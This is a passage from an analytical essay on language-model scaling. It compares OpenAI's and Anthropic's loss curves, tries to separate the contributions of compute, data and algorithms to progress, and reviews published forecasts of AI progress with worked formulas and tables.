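Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret the curve. The most obvious gap is compute, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If delayed scaling explains the fall, old and new models should lie close to a single curve on that plot. If methods or data have improved, the newer models should lie below the older models' curve.

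The loss figures alone leave room for almost any answer. Under the balanced law *L* = *E* + *KC*<sup>−*κ*</sup>, the increase in compute needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged method is

$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

The table uses the corrected Chinchilla value of *κ*, 0.178, which comes from a different kind of text and may be wrong for code. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss on its code, so the table includes three possible values. The last column assumes 50 times GPT-4's compute, roughly GPT-6 Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP.

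| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to reach 0.76 | Loss with 50 times GPT-4's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13 times GPT-4's | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1,100 times | 0.80 |

If the irreducible loss is 0.6, fifty times the compute would account for the whole fall without any better methods. If it is 0.7, the extra compute would account for about 70% of the fall. If it is 0.5, the formula predicts a loss below 0.76, so OpenAI would have got less from its compute than expected. An unknown part of GPT-6 Astra's compute also went into reinforcement learning, which makes the calculation even rougher.

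Compute figures would not show whether newer models had better text or better training methods, since both would put them below the old curve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) wants companies to publish results that would allow a cleaner comparison, such as the performance of new algorithms at the previous year's compute. If OpenAI trained a GPT-6.2-style model with the same amount of compute as GPT-4, the difference between the two models' losses would be due to the method and the data. The dates of training runs would help test the backlog explanation, and losses per byte on several kinds of text would help test for an artefact.

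### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered OpenAI's release in December 2026 with its own loss curve, published in Kaplan's post, which falls over the whole period. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this decline also seems to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. That may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

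This is modest evidence for gw's account. The curve bends more sharply at the company with the longer standstill, which looks more like catching up than a general acceleration in research. A general acceleration alone should bend both curves by similar amounts. Faster research or more compute may still explain some of the smaller acceleration at Anthropic.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, which is five times the estimate for GPT-4. With an unchanged method and the corrected Chinchilla constants, five times the compute shrinks the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss by only a quarter.

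Kaplan adds that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Such overestimates make extra compute look more effective than it was. Suppose a new model performs as well as the old method would with 10²⁷ FLOP. An outsider who thinks it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would credit better methods with a twofold efficiency gain. If it actually used 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain was tenfold. Anyone who fits capability against public compute estimates could be making the same mistake.

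Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That can be true even if training runs are modest, because researchers use compute for experiments too. A company can have a thousand times more computing power than any one model needs and use much of it to find the method for the next model.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and puts o3 at 147, the best non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

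Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, a skill that the base model's loss doesn't measure. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how a model can have high loss and still be capable. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

Ivanov also estimated how much open-weight models improve for reasons other than loss, using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any fall in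 loss. This split is uncertain because there were only 19 models and the later ones tended to have lower losses. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

Capability accelerated at different times at different companies. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, more than twice the rate for non-reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, without a second acceleration in the overall frontier. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks whether the cause was simply that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year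 after OpenAI.

In early 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a corresponding change in trend. In a METR research note that Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis. Benchmark scores depend both on how well a model predicts text and on how well it uses a long series of output tokens. OpenAI may have mainly improved its models' use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and relied more on better prediction after that. Benchmark scores could then rise steadily even though the loss was flat at first and fell steeply later.

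If this is right, we can infer little from the long plateau in the loss of OpenAI's models about how fast its products were improving. It also means that a forecaster who extends a capability index as though it depended only on pretraining compute is including gains from a different stage of training.

### Old and new models on old and new data

A researcher can separate the effects of two inputs by testing each value of one with each value of the other. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with an open model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to collections such as UltraFineWeb, which draw on far more of the web and contain text that a trained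 classifier picked as useful. They trained combinations of recipes and corpora on compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Loss on a single test set would not have been a fair comparison, because a model trained on Reddit links, for instance, would have an advantage on similar pages whatever else it could do. The researchers instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and estimated how much compute the 2019 combination would need to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better corpora improved scores as much as 12.0 times the compute would have, and the better recipes as much as 3.7 times.

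The two improvements were mostly independent. The sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and one for the corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Most of the 12-fold gain must have come from the quality of the text. A balanced run on 10¹⁹ FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, reads about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough for one pass. A balanced run on 10²¹ FLOP would read about 58 billion tokens, or more than six passes over OpenWebText. In larger runs, a bigger corpus would also help by reducing repetition, a benefit that the experiment hardly measures.

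Patel and Han give reasons why filtering might become less valuable as models grow. Poor text crowds out useful text in small models because they have little capacity, but large models have room for much more of it. A developer who filters strictly also has to make many more passes over the remaining text, and frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as they would be under balanced scaling. A larger corpus of lower average quality can then be the better choice.

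The 3.7 figure probably also understates what model research achieved. Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable. As runs grow, gradients (the signals that determine how each parameter changes) can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. A technique that prevents these problems may save little compute in a small run that would have worked anyway, but in a run ten million times larger, near 10²⁶ FLOP, it could determine whether training produces a finished model.

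If better data has driven progress in pretraining, that progress could slow when developers run short of new text, since they can filter a fixed collection only so many times. Patel and Han have no particular evidence that this is happening, and they did not test synthetic text. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who remarked that many past improvements in data came from the kind of work automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different corpora and comparing them. In that case, more research compute would lead to better data.

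### Gains that depend on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues give the standard historical estimate of algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 results on two standard texts, from models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a version of the additive formula in which each year of research has the same effect as adding parameters and data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the total improvement than better algorithms did.

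An estimate of this kind is a residual. The researchers measure how much compute and data grew, calculate how much improvement the formula predicts from that growth, and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes the effects of cleaner text, luckier settings and errors in the compute figures. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

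Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took the earlier work to imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and tried to account for it by removing well-known innovations from small models one at a time. These experiments explained less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations from the literature multiplied that by less than another 10, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

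Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time, with transformers. In the experiments, transformers' loss fell with a steeper exponent as compute grew, so their advantage widened with scale. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the results could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

The effect of a steeper exponent follows from the balanced law. Suppose the old method's loss above the irreducible loss is *K*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sup>−*κ*<sub>1</sub></sup> and the new method's is *K*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sup>−*κ*<sub>2</sub></sup>. Let *G* be the factor by which the old method would need more compute to match the new one. Then

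$$K_1(GC)^{-\kappa_1} = K_2C^{-\kappa_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/\kappa_1} C^{(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)/\kappa_1}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* cancels out and the gain *G* is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 11% larger, *G* grows as *C*<sup>0.11</sup>, so a run with 100,000 times the compute gets about 3.5 times the gain. In a similar example invented by Davidson, a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

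When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the division of credit for progress between the two is partly arbitrary. After the transformer was introduced in 2017, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers used more compute, but a study that compares old and new models counts that increase as algorithmic progress.

Davidson works through a case with two models. In 2025 a company trains one on 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains another on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with better algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company uses the new algorithms to train a model on the old compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, and the gain is 2.5-fold.

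Both calculations describe the same tenfold improvement. The first counts compute first, so the threefold increase in compute is worth 3 and the better algorithms are worth 3.3. The second counts algorithms first, so they are worth 2.5 and the same increase in compute is worth 4. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms are responsible for 52% of the improvement in the first calculation and 40% in the second. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, in which case compute grows little between measurements and the discrepancy is small. The discrepancy could be very large in a comparison that spans a decade.

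*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) uses another measure of output, a single capability scale that includes models tested on different benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The next table converts the various estimates to yearly rates.

| Study | Period | Output measured | Scale | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
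| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss | All models in the sample | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Small models | Under 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Frontier of 2023 | 2.2 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9, including data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recent models | Combined benchmarks | Models with known scores | About 6 |

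These rates differ too much to use interchangeably. Over five years, a rate of 1.9-fold a year compounds to 25-fold, while sixfold a year compounds to nearly 7,800-fold. The lowest rates come from small models, and the highest comes from benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning can raise without changing the loss. The studies also cover different years, so some of the spread may reflect a real change in the pace of research.

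### One curve and several causes

Suppose the loss depends on training compute *C*, unique data *U* and the state of the training method *M*. Over time it changes by

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\frac{dC}{dt} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial U}\frac{dU}{dt} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial M}\frac{dM}{dt}$$

The law of diminishing returns concerns ∂*L*/∂*C*, with the other two inputs fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic published the left side of the equation.

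OpenAI's loss fell by 0.156 a year. If its compute grew fivefold a year, the recent rate for frontier language models, the return to compute depends on how much of that fall came from text and methods. If they contributed nothing, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.22. If they contributed 0.10 of the 0.156, a tenfold increase lowered it by only 0.08. If they contributed all of it, the marginal product of compute was zero during the fastest improvement on record. A forecaster who extends the 2026 line against compute is in effect assuming that text and methods contributed nothing.

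The plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 is just as ambiguous. It could have occurred because the marginal product of compute was zero, because OpenAI left compute roughly unchanged, or because it trained smaller, cheaper models with better methods and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-4.5 is evidence against the first explanation, because it was larger and had a lower loss in the middle of the flat period. But it is only one model, and OpenAI had two years after GPT-4 to change its training text and methods as well.

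Companies use compute to search for better methods and to test which text to train on, so *M* and *U* partly depend on *C*. Even with complete figures for all three inputs, a regression on historical data could therefore link more compute to lower loss without showing whether the compute helped in the final training run or in the thousands of experiments before it. To measure the effect in the final run, a developer would have to train again with more compute and the same text and method, as in the experiments that repeat a fixed dataset. Few would pay to do this with a frontier model.

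## Forecasts and what each holds constant

The record of frontier models doesn't show how much of each year's improvement came from compute, so anyone who forecasts from compute has to make assumptions about training text and methods. These assumptions differ widely among published forecasts, and some are unstated.

### From diminishing returns to a slowdown

In a 2024 post on Econlib, Scott Sumner compared a language model to a student reading ever more economics textbooks. If each extra batch of text teaches a model less, he reasoned, superintelligence may arrive later than some of its proponents expect. He thought the same pattern had occurred in macroeconomics, which took up the theory of rational expectations in the 1970s, quickly found its useful applications, and then got stuck.

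The law of diminishing returns doesn't lead to this conclusion by itself. It describes how much one more unit of input adds. A slowdown is a fall in how much each year adds, which also depends on how many units developers add that year. Under the 2020 power law, each unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. But if compute grows fourfold a year, the loss falls by the same 6.7% every year, because 4<sup>−0.05</sup> is 0.933. That percentage shrinks only if compute grows more slowly or the curve stops holding. Ricardo's forecast needed a similar extra premise about farming methods.

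Gwern replied that AI researchers had already measured the diminishing returns and built them into their forecasts, and that what mattered was how fast returns diminished and how the different scaling laws interacted. For example, returns to text would diminish more slowly if extra compute could extract more from each document. Later experiments with strong weight decay and ensembles found that it could. Gwern also thought people had been declaring the text supply exhausted too early. Developers had reported training on a few million books, while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million books' worth of text.

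This is a good answer to anyone who presents diminishing returns as a new finding, but it is weaker if text runs short, because the compute curves come from runs with ample text. The economic law gives the direction of the effect for any fixed input but not its size, which a fitted curve can give only for inputs that varied in the runs used to fit it.

Sumner's forecast is hard to score because, as another commenter pointed out, almost any forecast is slower than somebody's. It looks wrong so far on general capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, seven months before the post. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and Sumner had said that methods other than adding text might make the forecast fail. The forecast did better on pretraining alone, because OpenAI's loss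 fell very slowly until early 2026.

### Compute as the twentieth power of accuracy

Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay that criticised the cropped axes of scaling graphs, restates the 2020 curves as costs. Ord defines accuracy, *a*, as 1 divided by the loss. Since the loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, the compute needed for a given accuracy is

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where *k* is a constant. For text the power is 11, and for parameters it is 13. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

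Ord assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute, which raises accuracy by 13% a year, compared with 7% from compute growth alone. Ord holds the power of 20 constant. In his account, a year of algorithmic progress only makes *k* three times smaller, so the next improvement still takes an extremely large amount of compute.

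The figure of 20 depends heavily on how Ord measures accuracy. Ord uses the reciprocal of the loss, which counts the irreducible loss as inaccuracy even though no model can remove it. If we measure only the distance above the irreducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla constants give a power of about 5.6. Ord also takes the bend in the 2022 curve on logarithmic axes as a sign that the compute required rises even faster than a power law. By Ord's measure it does, because accuracy can't exceed 1/*E*. But adding a constant to a power law is enough to produce the bend, so the bend doesn't show that training became less efficient.

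The assumption that algorithms leave the scaling law's exponent unchanged has not held up well. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes, so the exponent changed too. Ord allowed for a future step change like this, citing the human mind as proof that a system can learn without an entire internet of data.

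Ord's essay argues that progress per year can be impressive while progress per dollar is poor, and that revenue from a slightly better model may rise fast enough to pay for it. It does not predict that progress will slow. Ord credited algorithms with about 40% of the growth in effective compute. That share may have risen since, at least at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, like Kaplan, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

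### The trillion-dollar programmer

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended a similar curve, OpenAI's published power law for how often its models solved 23 programming problems. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and converted compute into dollars.

| Training budget | Share of programs that work |
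| --- | --- |
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |

Lohn assumed there would be enough text. The extrapolation also assumes that the training method, the price of compute and the way people use a finished model stay the same.

People had already found better ways to use GPT-4 before the brief came out. A system that adapted it for programming held the record on this kind of problem, at 94.4%. Lohn calculated that reaching this score through scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The record covers the whole set of problems, while the curve covers only the third-easiest of six difficulty levels. But GPT-4 by itself scored 67% on the whole set, against 74% on the curve, so comparing scores on the same problems would probably make the gain from better use look larger.

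Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen 49% a year since 2023, so a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much compute after three years. The extra compute makes little difference on a curve this flat.

Lohn also saw signs that developers were becoming reluctant to pay for larger runs. The time between successive GPT models had roughly doubled with each release, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. But spending kept rising, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

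### Efficiency that keeps doubling

The forecast in Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, is nearly the reverse of Lohn's, because it holds electrical power constant and lets efficiency grow. Efficiency here means the number of operations per year from each megawatt, and it doubles *γ* times a year. A developer first trains for a year and reaches a loss of *L*<sub>0</sub>. After *t* more years, the loss is

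$$L(t) = L_0\left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t}-1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-0.048}$$

The fraction is the compute added since the first year, measured in units of the first year's compute. Lu starts with 100,000 GPUs and a loss of 1.0, and asks how long it takes to reach 0.68, where the typical probability of the correct token is about one half. The formula gives these times:

| Doublings per year | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to reach 0.68 |
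| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 20 |
| 2 | fourfold | 6 |
| 3 | eightfold | 4 |

A developer with a tenth of the GPUs but three doublings a year would get there in about five years, well before the larger developer with half a doubling a year.

Efficiency seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's 2024 scaling study estimated that chip performance per watt improves 1.28-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated sixfold yearly algorithmic progress, and other estimates go as low as 2.8-fold. Multiplying the hardware gain by the algorithmic gain gives 3.6-fold to 7.7-fold a year, or about two to three doublings. The comparison with Lu's equation is rough, because the equation predicts loss and the sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores.

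The supply of text is a bigger problem for this forecast. Lu's equation assumes balanced training throughout, and Lu calls it a best case for that reason. Reaching 0.68 takes about 3,000 times the compute, so balanced training would need about 55 times the text. For a developer starting from the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B, that would be roughly 860 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. The equation also has no term for irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss on the test text were above 0.68, a model could not reach 0.68 however efficient training became.

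### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use diminishing returns to forecast how far ahead the richest developers can stay. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a training run, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. Both follow the curve

$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

Better hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms multiply what each operation achieves by 2.8. Both developers get these gains, so even the meek one's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year. The frontier developer also spends 3.57 times as much every year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in loss is

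$$\Delta L = 1070\,(10^{20})^{-0.155}\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

The gap is zero at the start and peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. By year 10 it has fallen to 0.09, although the frontier developer spends about 340,000 times as much by then. By year 20 it is 0.01. If the exponent is close to that of the 2020 compute curve, the gap peaks later, after about ten years.

Both curves assume that training text grows with compute. A shortage of text would strengthen the conclusion, because it would hurt the frontier developer first. A smaller, balanced run of 10²⁰ FLOP needs only about 18 billion tokens.

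The forecast's other assumptions are more open to doubt. It holds the training objective constant, so both developers' models learn to predict the same kind of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a model learns. Lorica highlights the gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, which shows how much a forecast based on loss can miss.

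The forecast also assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms at the same time, and that these algorithms help small and large runs equally. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a company can keep such an advantage to itself. If the best algorithms also work better at larger scales, as transformers did, the frontier developer's lead lasts longer.

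*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that the conclusion depends on how capability is measured. Suppose the two developers' compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year, with *b* larger. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, both developers approach it and the gap closes. If the measure grows with log *C*, the gap after *t* years is *t* log(*b*/*a*), which widens forever. The boundary between closing and widening is a measure that grows with log log *C*, for which the gap settles at a constant.

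If one model solves 99% of a set of tasks and another solves 99.9%, their scores differ by less than a percentage point, but the first fails ten times as often. Someone who checks the work every few hours may not care which model did it, while someone who wants to leave a model working alone for as long as possible will care a lot.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether cheap or small models are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap on a knowledge test was shrinking for cheap models at a fixed price per token, but seemed to be constant or growing for models with a fixed number of parameters. Fogelson and colleagues note that smaller open-weight models have often matched expensive ones within a year. But if the frontier improves steadily, a developer who is always nine months behind never gets any closer to it.

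### Whether compute itself can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) forecasts training compute rather than loss. It extends fourfold yearly growth to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and examines whether anything would prevent a training run of that size.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
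| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time needed for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. The study leaves open whether developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

The data range is very wide because it includes images and video. Epoch AI calculated that text on the indexed web, used once, could support a balanced run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the forecast of 2 × 10²⁹. A run of the forecast size needs about 800 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI made up the difference by counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion. If models learn much less from those tokens than from text, data could become the limit before power does. The study left out synthetic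 data but estimated that generating a training set might take as much compute as training on it.

Training compute is growing roughly as forecast. Fourfold growth a year from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 gives about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The largest run in one of Epoch AI's summaries is Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still forecasts exponential growth to the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

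Chip supply may limit how long training compute can keep growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year needs its share of the supply to grow 1.6-fold a year. A developer that started with a tenth of the world's supply would need all of it in about five years, unless it trained for longer or used a larger fraction of its chips for training. There is room for now, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

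Compute at the frontier is also a poor guide to how much every leading developer uses. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and backslashN relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that the company's strongest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only most models.

### Two opposite errors

These forecasts would respond very differently if the supply of text stopped growing.

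| Forecast | Main things held constant | Effect of fixed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, for Forethought | The power linking compute to accuracy | Higher accuracy costs even more |
| Lohn | Method, prices and use of models | Pass rates fall below the curve |
| Lu | Power use and balanced training | The target takes longer or moves out of reach |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training objective and equal access to algorithms | Small budgets catch up sooner |
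| Epoch AI | Growth in compute | Large runs remain possible but achieve less |

Extending a balanced-scaling curve into a period when text is fixed produces a forecast loss that is too low. Someone who combined Epoch AI's compute forecast with Lu's equation without checking the supply of text would make this error. Kaplan and colleagues warned about it when they published the 2020 curve, but a reader who sees only the straight line will miss the warning. The error is also hard to notice early on, because fixing the text makes little difference at first.

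The opposite error is to apply the ceiling for one dataset and one training method to developers who keep improving both. People made this mistake between 2020 and 2022 when, by Gwern's account, they announced that the text had run out. Such predictions are too pessimistic, as Ricardo's was.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with natural text running out at around the same time. Progress that took six years after ChatGPT's release might then take 20 to 25 years. The paper states that this follows only if reinforcement learning fails to create new, general capabilities and pretraining hasn't already reached some crucial level.

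Progress in methods may also depend on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the paper's model this means their growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, so would the time horizon. If the model is right, a forecast that assumes slower compute growth but keeps methods improving at the old rate would be too optimistic.

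### Five years of fourfold growth

The earlier example, with 50 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.994, can show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years, or 1,024-fold in all, and the corrected Chinchilla constants still hold.

With balanced scaling, the training text nearly doubles each year and reaches about 29 trillion tokens. If the text is fixed, the developer trains on the same trillion tokens in a single pass and puts all the extra compute into a larger model.

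A third case keeps the trillion tokens but lets methods improve, so that each year developers get 1.4 times as much out of every token as the year before. After five years, the text is worth 5.4 trillion fresh tokens. Kim and colleagues estimated a 5.17-fold gain for unlimited compute on small datasets, so this case assumes that developers can achieve slightly more than that in practice and at a far larger scale. It also assumes that each token's worth of extra data takes as much compute as a fresh token, much as extra passes do. The rest of the compute goes into a larger model.

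| Year | Compute | Balanced | Fixed text | Fixed text, better methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1× | 1.994 | 1.994 | 1.994 |
| 1 | 4× | 1.955 | 1.959 | 1.956 |
| 2 | 16× | 1.925 | 1.937 | 1.928 |
| 3 | 64× | 1.901 | 1.924 | 1.907 |
| 4 | 256× | 1.883 | 1.916 | 1.890 |
| 5 | 1,024× | 1.869 | 1.910 | 1.878 |

A difference of 0.042 in loss is easier to interpret when converted into compute. Balanced scaling would reach a loss of 1.910 with about 36 times the starting compute, after 2.6 years. The developer with fixed text has used about 28 times as much compute as a balanced developer would need for the same result. With better methods, the developer reaches a final loss that would take balanced scaling about 400 times the starting compute, or 4.3 years of growth.

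The result depends on how fast data efficiency improves. If the text grew by 3% a year, as Kim and colleagues assume for the web, and methods stayed the same, the loss after five years would be 1.906. If data efficiency doubled every year, the loss would match the balanced case. Faster gains would hardly help under these assumptions, because compute would then be the limit. If better methods took no extra compute, a 1.4-fold yearly gain in data efficiency would bring the loss to 1.871.

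The forecast also depends on the fitted exponents. With those that Videau and colleagues fitted to the Farseer runs, 1,024 times the compute on fixed text brings as much improvement as about 46 times the compute with balanced scaling. With those from their own runs, the equivalent is only about 6 times. So if neither the text nor the method changes, five years of compute growing fourfold a year would bring as much improvement as between 1.3 and 2.8 years of balanced growth at the same rate.
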